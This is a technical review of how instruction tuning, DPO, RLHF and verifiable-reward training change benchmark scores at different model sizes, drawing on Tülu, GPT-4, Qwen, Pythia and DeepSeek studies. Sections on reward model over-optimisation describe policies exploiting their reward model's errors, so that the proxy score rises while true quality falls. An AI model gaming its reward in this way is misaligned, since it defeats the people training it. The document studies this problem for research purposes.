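A year after InstructGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base GPT-4 with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining.

Scores on individual exams changed much more, rising on 13 and falling on 15. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Much of this variation may be noise. The AMC 12, a mathematics contest, has 25 questions, so its rise from 20% to 32% amounts to three more correct answers. The models also wrote a randomly sampled explanation before each answer, so a second run would have given somewhat different scores.

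The prompts contained worked examples with explanations, so the result resembles Anthropic's few-shot finding at 13B and 52B. OpenAI did not compare the models on written answers because its method for testing those probably favoured a model that follows instructions. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training method secret, so the result can't show how the effect of RLHF depends on size, or whether adding pretraining text prevented a loss.

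More recent experiments have also found that preference or alignment training need not lower scores, though results can vary greatly between tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with material meant to teach beneficial behaviour. The resulting model scored 76.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, against 71.5% for a model trained with the same amount of computation but without that material. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, it scored 30.5% against 23.4%. Both models had been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison measures the effect of the added material, not the gain over a base model.

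Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with a form of DPO whose loss included an instruction-tuning term. Across eight runs on tasks involving financial filings, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on information extraction and by 30 points on a routing task. Much of the routing drop appeared at a stage of training when the model temporarily stopped following the required answer format.

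## Tülu, 2023 to 2025: the smallest models gained most on several tests

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) builds its Tülu models by tuning open base models from Meta. For the first version, in 2023, Wang and colleagues tuned the original LLaMA models (7B, 13B, 30B and 65B parameters) on the same mixture of data and tested each model before and after tuning.

 The 7B model gained most on four of the five tests, roughly the reverse of what happened with FLAN.

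The mixture combined seven datasets, four written by humans and three containing answers from OpenAI's models. The human-written datasets include a sample of Google's 2022 Flan collection and a set of chain-of-thought examples. The table shows the gains, with simple averages that are not in the paper.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | +13.3 | +7.0 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
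| GSM (grade-school arithmetic) | +15.0 | +26.0 | +17.0 | +9.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | +5.5 | +4.0 | +2.4 | −3.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in 11 languages) | +5.1 | +2.4 | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| HumanEval (programming, pass@10) | +8.6 | +7.3 | +5.2 | +2.5 |
| Average | +9.5 | +9.3 | +4.9 | +1.6 |

The GSM row is the least reliable. Wang and colleagues used only 200 GSM questions, so each gain has a standard error of roughly 4 or 5 points, and the difference between the 7B and 65B gains could be due to chance. GSM is also not a held-out test. *Camels in a Changing Climate*, the Tülu 2 paper by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), notes that the chain-of-thought examples include GSM's training questions.

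The researchers also trained the 30B and 65B models slightly differently, using half the learning rate of the smaller models and cutting training examples off at 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048.

### A lack of room does not explain the decline

Larger models started with higher scores and had less room to improve, so it helps to compare the share of errors that tuning removed. On MMLU, the 7B base model scored 31.5, which left 68.5 points of error, and tuning removed 13.3 of them, or 19%. The 65B model had 41.3 points of error, and tuning removed 0.5, or 1%. Removing 19% would have raised its score by 8 points. For the two sizes in between, tuning removed 12% and 7%, so the gains decline steadily with size on this measure too.

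On arithmetic, the shares are 17%, 30%, 27% and 18%, with no steady trend. The gain in points is small at 65B mostly because the starting score was higher.

The MMLU result also holds with five worked examples in the prompt, with gains of 13.3, 5.5, 0.5 and −2.5 points. The examples raised the 7B base model's score only from 31.5 to 33.8, so its gain from tuning probably came from more than learning the format.

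Other results depend more on how performance is measured. The 65B model lost points on BBH only when it wrote out its reasoning, and gained 2.2 points when it answered directly. On HumanEval, the pass@1 gains were 7.6, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.7, and did not shrink beyond 13B.

### Size, or the strength of the base model?

Wang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does little to improve abilities that are already strong in the base model, and they warn that careless tuning can make a model forget some of them. On this view, the 65B model gained little on MMLU because it could already answer well, and any forgetting lowered its score.

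If so, the gain should depend on how good the base model is, whatever its size. The researchers tuned four base models of about 7B parameters on the same mixture, which gives a partial test:

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | MMLU, base | Gain | GSM, base | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 25.0 | +7.6 | 3.0 | +10.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 25.8 | +9.0 | 3.5 | +12.5 |
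| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 31.5 | +13.3 | 10.0 | +15.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 41.8 | +7.4 | 12.0 | +25.0 |

The MMLU gain rises and then falls as the base model improves. Tuning helps a model use what it learned in pretraining, so it adds little if the model learned little or could already use most of what it learned. LLaMA-2 7B is about half the size of the original LLaMA 13B, but it started at almost the same MMLU score (41.8 and 42.3, respectively) and gained almost the same amount (7.4 and 7.0).

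On GSM there is no fall, perhaps because even the best of these base models solved only 12% of the problems.

This may help reconcile Tülu with FLAN. The 8.6B LaMDA model was trained on only 132 billion tokens, fewer than OPT, so FLAN's small models may have been on the rising side of the curve and the LLaMA models on the falling side. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because OPT gained and FLAN's 8B model got worse.

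A stronger base model can also gain more than a weaker one. LLaMA-2 70B, trained on the same mixture, gained 2.8 points on MMLU, 19 on GSM and 1.5 on BBH, and each of these changes was better than that of the weaker LLaMA 65B. Some of the poor results at 65B may therefore come from that model or its training settings.

### The data can decide the sign

Wang and colleagues also tuned LLaMA 13B on each of 12 datasets separately. Here are the gains for five of them and for the full mixture:

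| Tuning data | MMLU | GSM | BBH | TydiQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Natural Instructions | +7.4 | −10.5 | −34.8 | +7.0 | −15.7 |
| Chain-of-thought examples | +1.9 | +25.5 | +2.6 | +4.6 | −4.9 |
| Self-Instruct | −11.9 | −3.5 | −8.6 | −1.9 | −16.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | +4.6 | +2.0 | −0.5 | −19.7 | +8.0 |
| ShareGPT | +7.0 | +12.5 | +1.1 | −12.7 | +5.5 |
| Full mixture | +7.0 | +26.0 | +4.0 | +2.4 | +7.3 |

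Training on Super-Natural Instructions cut the BBH score from 39.3 to 4.5 but raised MMLU by more than the full mixture did. Of the 12 datasets, eight lowered BBH, eight lowered TydiQA, and only one lowered MMLU. Whether instruction tuning raised or lowered a score at 13B therefore depended on the dataset and the test.

The researchers attribute the losses on GSM and TydiQA mainly to gaps in the tuning data. Many datasets contain little step-by-step reasoning or non-English text, so the model may forget how to handle them. But a change in format can look like forgetting. After tuning on Super-Natural Instructions, the 7B model scored 3.3 on BBH with written reasoning but 37.4 with direct answers, 5.2 points above its base version, so it had evidently kept the ability to do the tasks. The 13B model scored only 9.4 with direct answers, so its problem went beyond written reasoning.

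Training on the Self-Instruct dataset raised the 7B model's MMLU score by 4.1 points but lowered the 13B model's by 11.9. The untuned GPT-3 generated the dataset's examples, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their quality is poor. Perhaps the answers were good enough to help the weaker 7B model but worse than what the 13B model could already produce.

*Olmo 3* (2025), from a more recent Ai2 project, reports a similar problem. Further supervised training on the preferred answers from a preference dataset lowered a tuned model's score on every test, but DPO on the same dataset raised performance. The paper suggests this happened because the preferred answers, which came from Qwen3 32B, were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. DPO trains the model on the difference between a better and a worse answer, so it can still help when neither is especially good.

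### Tülu 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B

Tülu 2 used LLaMA-2 and a new data mixture. All three base models had the same 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, so this comparison of sizes is cleaner than the first.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +8.6 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| GSM | +22.0 | +21.0 | +17.5 |
| BBH | +9.2 | +0.6 | +2.4 |
| TydiQA | −4.8 | −3.3 | −9.0 |
| HumanEval, pass@10 | +10.1 | +16.5 | +8.4 |
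| Average | +9.0 | +7.6 | +4.4 |

The average gain again shrank with size, though less than before. On arithmetic, the 70B model gained the fewest points, but tuning removed 39% of its errors, compared with 28% of the 13B model's and 25% of the 7B model's.

Ivison and colleagues also tuned the same models with adapters. Full tuning scored higher on BBH at 7B (48.5 against 45.7), but the adapter scored higher at 70B (71.6 against 68.4). On TydiQA, the 70B model lost 1.7 points with the adapter and 9.0 with full tuning. This fits the idea that full tuning damages some abilities of a strong model, although the adapter runs also used a different learning rate and more passes over the data.

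The researchers suggest that the quality of the tuning data may matter less for larger models. Their new mixture improved the overall average by 13% at 7B but by only 1% at 70B. On the five tests in the table, the averages for the old and new mixtures differ by 0.2 points or less at every size. The evidence for their suggestion therefore comes from the other tests in the overall average, which measure how the models behave as assistants and cover toxicity, truthfulness and open-ended requests.

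### Preference training in Tülu 2

Ivison and colleagues then applied DPO with the same data and settings at each size. The next table shows how much the scores changed from those of the instruction-tuned model. AlpacaEval is the percentage of requests on which GPT-4 rates the model's answer above one from an older OpenAI model, and MT-Bench is GPT-4's grade out of 10 for short conversations.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
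|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| GSM | +0.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| BBH | −3.0 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| TydiQA | −1.9 | −13.5 | −17.8 |
| HumanEval, pass@10 | +3.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| AlpacaEval | +11.2 | +10.6 | +8.5 |
| MT-Bench | −0.03 | +0.30 | +0.40 |

Ivison and colleagues report that preference training changed the average score by +1.6 points at 7B, +0.1 at 13B and −1.7 at 70B. The average covers the tests above except MT-Bench, plus a toxicity test. TydiQA accounts for the loss at 70B. Without it, the average rises at every size, by 3.1 points at 7B, 2.4 at 13B and 1.0 at 70B.

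After DPO, the 70B model scored 35.8 on TydiQA, below the 7B model's 44.5. The researchers point out that both training stages used mostly English data. Longer answers may also have lowered the scores, because TydiQA is scored by F1, which penalises extra words. DPO lengthened the models' AlpacaEval answers by 15% at 7B, 37% at 13B and 40% at 70B, and the TydiQA losses also grew with model size.

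Large models show no such disadvantage in the judged quality of their answers. On AlpacaEval, larger models gained fewer points from DPO, but the 70B model already won 86.6% of comparisons beforehand, and DPO removed 63% of its remaining losses, compared with 43% for the 7B model. On MT-Bench, the gain grows with model size.

### Tülu 3: three stages at 8B, 70B and 405B

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 3.1 in three stages: supervised instruction tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The stage-by-stage results start with the instruction-tuned models, so they show what the later stages added but not how much the supervised stage added to the base models. MATH has harder mathematics problems than GSM, and IFEval tests whether an answer follows precise instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs.

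| Test | DPO, 8B | 70B | 405B | Verifiable rewards, 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +10.5 | +8.6 | −3.5 | +1.7 | +0.7 | +7.4 |
| GSM | +8.1 | +2.4 | +0.6 | +3.3 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| IFEval | +8.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 | +1.3 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +21.1 | +23.3 | +19.4 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| MMLU | +2.8 | +4.4 | +2.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| HumanEval, pass@10 | −2.3 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.3 |

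DPO helped the smaller models much more than the larger ones on mathematics, but some of that gain seems to be specific to the MATH benchmark. On DeepMind Mathematics, a test the researchers did not look at during development, DPO raised the score by 0.7 points at 8B and lowered it by 0.3 at 70B. They think the models had overfit to MATH's answer format.

Verifiable rewards raised the MATH score most at 405B. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) draws attention to this result and suggests that larger models are better suited to complex tasks that need specialised data. Three details make the effect of size less clear:

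- DPO had just lowered the 405B model's MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, so almost half of the 7.4 points made up for that loss. The remaining 3.9 points are still more than the smaller models gained at this stage.
- The 405B model trained only on MATH problems. The 8B and 70B models trained on a mixture in which MATH made up about a quarter of the prompts.
- The 70B model barely moved away from its starting point during the run. Its small gain may say more about the training settings than about its size.

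However, Lambert and colleagues stopped the 405B run after only 75 steps because they lacked computing power. The MATH score was still rising, so the gain could have been larger.

Outside MATH, there is no sign that verifiable rewards work better at 405B than at smaller sizes. Over the nine other tests that all three sizes share, the average gain was 0.5 points at 8B, zero at 70B and 0.3 at 405B. Differences this small mean little, since the 70B model's average varied from 70.0 to 72.6 when only the random seed of the supervised stage changed.

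### Supervised and reinforcement stages may depend on size in opposite ways

The two kinds of training plausibly help different models because their answers come from different places. Supervised tuning trains a model on answers from other sources, which help most when they are better than the model's own. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the model produces, so a model that rarely solves a problem has little to learn from. A stronger model would therefore gain less from supervised tuning and more from reinforcement learning, at least until it solves nearly every problem.

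The evidence that smaller models gain more from supervised tuning is fairly good. Average gains shrank as model size increased in both Tülu 1 and Tülu 2, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a related pattern in Ai2's own base models. A late stage of pretraining on selected web text, mathematics and Flan instruction data raised their average over ten tests by 11.8 points at 1B, 9.9 at 7B, 9.4 at 13B and 7.0 at 32B.

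That recipe's late stage includes GSM's training questions, and it raised the 7B model's GSM score from 24.1 to 67.5 before any instruction tuning. In Tülu 1, similar data was part of the instruction tuning. Gains measured from a newer base model may therefore leave out much of the improvement that older experiments attributed to tuning, especially for small models.

The evidence for the reinforcement learning half is much weaker, because it comes from one test and three runs with different data. On GSM, the 8B model gained more points than the 405B model, which already scored 94.2 before this stage. The smaller models also gained more on MATH from DPO and verifiable rewards combined: 12.2 points at 8B and 9.3 at 70B, compared with 3.9 at 405B.

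## Preference training and reinforcement learning repeated at several model sizes

In Anthropic's RLHF experiments and in Tülu 3, the training varied along with model size. Several other studies have tried to isolate the effect of size by repeating one method on models of different sizes. Some track the reward a model obtains, some ask a judge which answers are better, and some use capability benchmarks. A larger model can gain more than a smaller one on one of these measures and less on another.

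### Optimising against an imperfect reward model

A policy can exploit its reward model's mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, because human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then trained each policy against a proxy while recording its gold score.

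They express the result in terms of the distance $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$ between the policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, and for best-of-$n$ sampling (writing $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest), the gold score follows

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

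with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The $\alpha$ term is the benefit of moving towards answers the proxy likes, and the $\beta$ term is the damage from its mistakes. Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero gives the highest gold score that reinforcement learning can reach:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With a larger proxy reward model, $\beta$ fell and $\alpha$ stayed about the same. If $\alpha$ is 1, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak gold score from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raises it from 1.4 to 1.8. A larger reward model therefore allows more training before the gold score falls, and the score peaks higher.

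Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of policy size by comparing 1.2B and 6B policies with the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. The 6B policy had higher gold scores throughout but gained less between its start and its peak. Each policy peaked at almost the same distance from its initial policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Results were similar with a 3B proxy.

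This result covers only reward and only two policy sizes. A reward has no fixed maximum, so the smaller gain isn't the kind of ceiling effect a percentage score can have, although good answers may still be harder to improve than poor ones.

### Direct preference training at 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B

DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of Pythia, an open model family, to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the drift penalty. GPT-4 then judged whether the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

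Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points. The 1B model started to over-optimise almost immediately and had the lowest win rates. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with IPO.

At first sight this conflicts with Gao and colleagues, who found that policy size made little difference to over-optimisation. But a model in DPO does two jobs. Its implicit reward for an answer is

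$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Because the policy also defines the reward, a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues varied the two separately and found that enlarging the reward model, rather than the policy, reduced over-optimisation. The same effect might explain the Pythia result, though the causes of over-optimisation could differ between the two methods.

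Rafailov and colleagues also found that the implicit reward of smaller models depended more on answer length. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features of the preference data. A rule like "longer is better" resembles the narrow rules that may have hurt FLAN's small models. It often matches raters' preferences, but it fails once the answers become too long.

The same training settings changed small models more than large ones. With the same drift penalty, the 1B Pythia model ended up much further from its starting point than the larger ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the 1.2B policy had moved further than the 6B policy after the same number of steps. A recipe that changes a large model only slightly may therefore change a small one substantially. This could have contributed to the capability losses in Anthropic's small models, but neither of these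 studies tested capability.

### Benchmark gains shrank from 9B to 200B

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) measured capability. They applied reinforcement learning to instruction-tuned GLM models with about 9B, 32B and 200B parameters, keeping the reward model and the training method fixed. They trained the reward model on human preferences and on labels marking answers to mathematics and programming problems as right or wrong.

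With a 32B reward model, the average gain on three tests (MATH, the programming test LiveCodeBench and the science test GPQA) fell steadily from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B policy. The gain also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200B parameters. These figures appear to be percentage points, since the paper's scores for the 9B policy give an average gain of 4.5 points in one of the runs with the 32B reward model.

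The paper doesn't report starting scores for the larger policies, so the share of their errors that reinforcement learning removed can only be estimated roughly. The 9B policy averaged 32.3 on the three tests before reinforcement learning, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. For the 200B policy's gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share, it would have had to start at about 71. A score that high seems unlikely for a 2024 model on tests this hard, so the larger policy probably gained less both in points and in the share of errors removed.

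This trend is the opposite of the one in Anthropic's RLHF study, where the 13B and 52B models gained and smaller ones lost. The two results are compatible because Hou and colleagues' smallest policy had 9B parameters, close to where Anthropic's losses ended. The benefit of RLHF could turn positive at around that size and shrink again in much larger models. But the two training recipes differ too much to combine their results into one curve.

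*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports what it calls a positive trend with model size. Its evidence is that a new way of selecting training prompts beat ordinary RLHF on a large model. This compares two versions of RLHF, so it doesn't show whether large models gain more from RLHF than small ones.

### Why a large policy might gain less from the same reward model

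Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model add noise to the training. A formula from Gao and colleagues shows how noise could matter more for a stronger policy. Suppose an answer's true quality is $X$, and the reward model sees $X + Z$, where $Z$ is an independent error. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

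Suppose the error in the reward model's scores has a variance of 1. If the quality of the policy's answers has a variance of 4, then on average 80% of an answer's lead in score reflects better quality, and the rest is luck. If the variance of quality is only 1, that share falls to half. A strong policy may solve a given problem nearly every time or fail it nearly every time, which leaves less variation to learn from. Its remaining mistakes may also be subtler, which would make the reward model's errors larger.

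The training curves fit this account. The 9B policy's reward kept rising throughout training, but its scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly and then levelled off. However, larger policies still gained less with the 200B reward model, so a reward model as large as the biggest policy wasn't enough to remove the effect. Another possible explanation is that the researchers did most of their experiments at 9B, and a training method that works well at that size may suit a 200B model less well.

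A larger reward model did help the 9B policy on reasoning tests. The table shows the change from the instruction-tuned model under PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF:

| Reward model | Answers per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | +3.2 | +2.3 | +3.0 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 32B | 4 | +5.3 | +4.8 | +3.3 | +1.2 | −1.0 |
| 9B | 16 | +4.6 | +3.7 | +3.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
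| 32B | 16 | +5.1 | +5.2 | +4.0 | +1.9 | −2.0 |

Using the larger reward model improved reasoning but slightly lowered MMLU scores. On AlignBench, which grades answers for how well they match people's preferences, the policy trained with the smaller reward model was clearly better. Hou and colleagues think the larger one may have overfitted to noise in the preference data.

### A preference-training gain at 8B and 32B

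*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to look up information by asking one question at a time. The models first learned to imitate good questions, then were trained with DPO on pairs of candidate questions, where the preferred question usually led to the required evidence sooner. The paper measured how often a model ranked the better question of a pair first, and how much DPO improved this over imitation alone.

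| Size | Gain on all pairs (95% interval) | Gain on pairs of similar length (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | +0.043 (0.012 to 0.074) | +0.059 (0.017 to 0.096) |
| 32B | +0.031 (0.001 to 0.063) | +0.009 (−0.029 to 0.044) |

On pairs of similar length, the 8B model's gain looks more than six times the 32B model's. But Levy and colleagues didn't test the difference between the two gains, and a rough calculation that treats the results as independent puts it at 0.050, give or take 0.054. Across all pairs, the two models' gains are close. These results are weak evidence that preference training helps smaller models more.

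How accurately a model's implicit reward ranks pairs of answers is also an unreliable guide to the quality of the model's own answers. In their Pythia experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between the two among models of the same size.

Levy and colleagues measured how much of the required evidence models of three sizes found after the imitation stage. On the MuSiQue tasks, imitation increased the share found by 11.0 points at 1.7B, 4.3 at 4B and 4.9 at 8B, compared with the same model given only a prompt. On StrategyQA, the gains were 3.1, 6.4 and 8.0 points. With the same trained models, the gain was therefore largest at the smallest size on MuSiQue and at the largest size on StrategyQA.

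### How many examples a correction takes

Canale counted the training examples each model needed to reach fixed targets, rather than measuring the gain from a fixed amount of training. The study used Qwen2.5 base models at seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B and trained a small adapter for each with the same settings. The targets were at most 10% false answers on TruthfulQA, at most 5% risky answers to questions about dispositions such as power-seeking, and agreement with the user's stated view in at most 55% of cases, where 50% is neutral.

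A run counted as successful only if it still met the target at the next checkpoint and its MMLU score stayed within 2 points of where it began. The number of examples $D$ then follows a power law in model size:

$$D(N) \propto N^{a}, \qquad \text{compute} \propto N^{a+1}$$

The exponent for compute is higher by one than the exponent for the number of examples, $a$, because the compute needed to process an example grows in proportion to the model's size. For false answers $a$ was −1.05, so doubling the model's size roughly halved the number of examples needed. For risky dispositions it was −0.52, or about 30% fewer examples per doubling. The corresponding compute exponents are −0.05 and 0.48, so correcting false answers took about the same compute at every size, while correcting risky dispositions took more in larger models. For agreement with the user the compute exponent was 0.89, but the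 interval was too wide to tell whether compute grew more slowly than model size.

The result for false answers depends heavily on the models' starting rates. The untrained 0.5B model gave false answers 53% of the time and the untrained 72B model 12%, so the largest model was only 2 points from its target. When Canale instead set each model's target at half its starting rate, the compute exponent rose to 0.57. The dispositions result is more robust, because untrained models of every size gave risky answers 37% to 48% of the time, and the exponent barely changed under a relative target.

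These exponents describe effort, and the MMLU condition only limits how much capability a run may lose. The condition still revealed a difference between sizes. The 0.5B model met its target in only one of six runs on false answers and dispositions, because it lost capability during training. In a repeat with five Qwen3 models, the 0.6B model never met either target. This supports the idea that very small models lose more capability in alignment training. Among the other Qwen3 models, the number of examples needed to correct dispositions hardly changed with size.

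### Verifiable rewards from 0.5B to 72B

If noise in the reward model limits large policies, they should do better when a program checks the answers. Tülu 3's 405B model gained more on MATH from verifiable rewards than the smaller models did, but it trained on different data.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used the same mathematics problems, more than 50,000 of them, and the same settings for all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. They ran each configuration three times, for both base and instruction-tuned models. Their measure is the share of 500 held-out problems that a model gets wrong, $L$, which falls with the amount of training data or compute, $X$:

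$$\log L = -k(N)\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

A model with a larger $k$ learns more efficiently, and ten times as much training removes a share $1 - 10^{-k}$ of its errors. In the second formula, $k$ grows with model size towards a limit, reaching half of that limit at $N_0$ parameters and three-quarters at $3N_0$. In the experiments, $k$ increased with each increase in model size, but by much less beyond 32B. Curves fitted on models up to 32B closely predicted how the 72B model learned, and the same formulas also fitted four Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B.

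Since $k$ describes the share of errors removed, a higher $k$ doesn't guarantee a larger gain in points. In a made-up example, a small model that gets 90% of the problems wrong and has a $k$ of 0.05 removes 11% of its errors with ten times as much training, a gain of 9.8 points. A large model that gets 40% wrong and has a $k$ of 0.10 removes 21% of its errors with the same increase but gains only 8.2 points.

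In Hou and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the share of errors removed probably fell with model size. Exact checking is a plausible reason for the difference, since a program's checks don't become less reliable as the answers improve. But the studies also differ in models, data and amount of training, so the comparison doesn't prove that exact checking is the cause.

The training algorithm suggests another reason why small models learn less efficiently. Tan and colleagues used GRPO, which has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, or all are right, no answer is better than average and the group teaches nothing. For a group of 16 and a model that solves the problem with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

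$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

This is 97% if $p$ is 0.2 but only 15% if $p$ is 0.01, so a small model would waste most of its attempts on hard problems. A large model that solves nearly every problem would also waste most of its attempts, so efficiency should depend on how well the problems match the model's ability. Tan and colleagues ordered the problems by how often a 7B model solved them, so the training order suited some model sizes better than others.

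They also write that only parameter count varies in their comparison. Canale, who used the same model family, points out that the models also differ in depth, width and pretraining settings, so parameter count alone may not explain the trend.

The benefits were mostly confined to mathematics. Scores improved on four other mathematics tests but rose only slightly on HumanEval and a general science test. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles. So larger models can learn more efficiently from the reward but also lose more on a task outside their training.

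### Learning from a larger model's reasoning

A small model that rarely solves a problem can instead learn from the solutions of a model that does. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both this approach and reinforcement learning. The company DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to its large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, rewarding it for correct answers and for following a format. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use reward models at this stage because its researchers had found that policies exploit them during long training.

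After further stages produced the finished DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used its outputs to train smaller models, a method called distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled models beat the original instruction-tuned versions. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, they include Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B, trained on about 800,000 selected examples, and an 8B Llama model. The distilled models also did better than the smaller models that DeepSeek tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

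This fits the Tülu results, which suggest that supervised training helps weaker models more and reinforcement learning helps stronger ones more. The large model's solutions also give a small model a target for every token instead of one reward per answer. But the comparison may partly reflect how much training went into each method. The 800,000 examples draw on all the reinforcement learning done on the large model, while a small model trained directly has to find good solutions during its own training.

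To find out how distillation's advantage over reinforcement learning changes with model size, researchers would need to run both methods on the same problems at several sizes and include the compute used to train the teacher. The advantage should shrink as the student approaches the teacher's ability. A developer's strongest model has no better teacher to copy, so reinforcement learning may help that model more, even if distillation works better for every smaller one.

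## Base and tuned versions of open models compared in 2026

Many developers of open models release both a base version and a tuned one, so researchers can compare the two without doing any training themselves. In 2026 several groups did so for models with between 0.3 billion and about 1 trillion parameters, a much wider range than in most earlier experiments. But these researchers did not control how the developers tuned the models, so a difference between two sizes may come from a difference in training.

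### Opposite trends on two tests

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested eight such pairs in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* Each model attempted every problem 20 times, and its score, pass@20, is the share of problems it solved at least once. Math-500 has 500 advanced mathematics problems. GSM8K is the grade-school arithmetic test labeled GSM in the Tülu tables. MedCalc covers clinical calculations, such as a dose or a risk score. The table shows the points gained from tuning, with the smallest model first.

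| Model | Math-500 | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, 8 examples | MedCalc, zero-shot | MedCalc, 1 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | +3.0 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −12.3 | +5.0 |
| SmolLM, 3B | +14.2 | −14.5 | −3.2 | −22.6 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3, 3B | +38.2 | +5.2 | +7.4 | −33.1 | −11.9 |
| Qwen3, 8B | −12.4 | −29.7 | +3.1 | +4.8 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3, 14B | −10.8 | −30.7 | +1.2 | −9.9 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3, 70B | +7.2 | −32.7 | −3.9 | −6.8 | −19.1 |
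| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +5.4 | −26.7 | −1.3 | +2.8 | −4.2 |
| Kimi-K2, about 1 trillion | +0.4 | −31.2 | −2.1 | −6.1 | −14.6 |

In one paper, small models seem to gain the most from tuning on one test and lose the most on another. On Math-500, tuning raised the 3B Llama's score from 29.0% to 67.2%, while no model of 8B or larger gained more than 7.2 points. On MedCalc without examples, the two 3B models lost the most.

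The share of Math-500 errors that tuning removed does not track model size closely. Tuning removed 54% and 51% of the errors of the two 3B models, and 53% of those of DeepSeek-V3.1, whose base version already scored 89.8%. It removed only 12% of the errors of the 0.6B Qwen3, the smallest model compared.

The MedCalc trend depends on the scores for two base models, the 3B Llama and the 3B SmolLM. Their scores are identical to two decimal places in six of the seven question categories, and their overall scores are 62.08 and 61.89. Two unrelated models would hardly ever match so closely, so at least one set of scores looks like a copying error, and one of the two large losses may not exist. Without these two models, the changes range from −12.3 to +4.8, with no obvious relation to model size.

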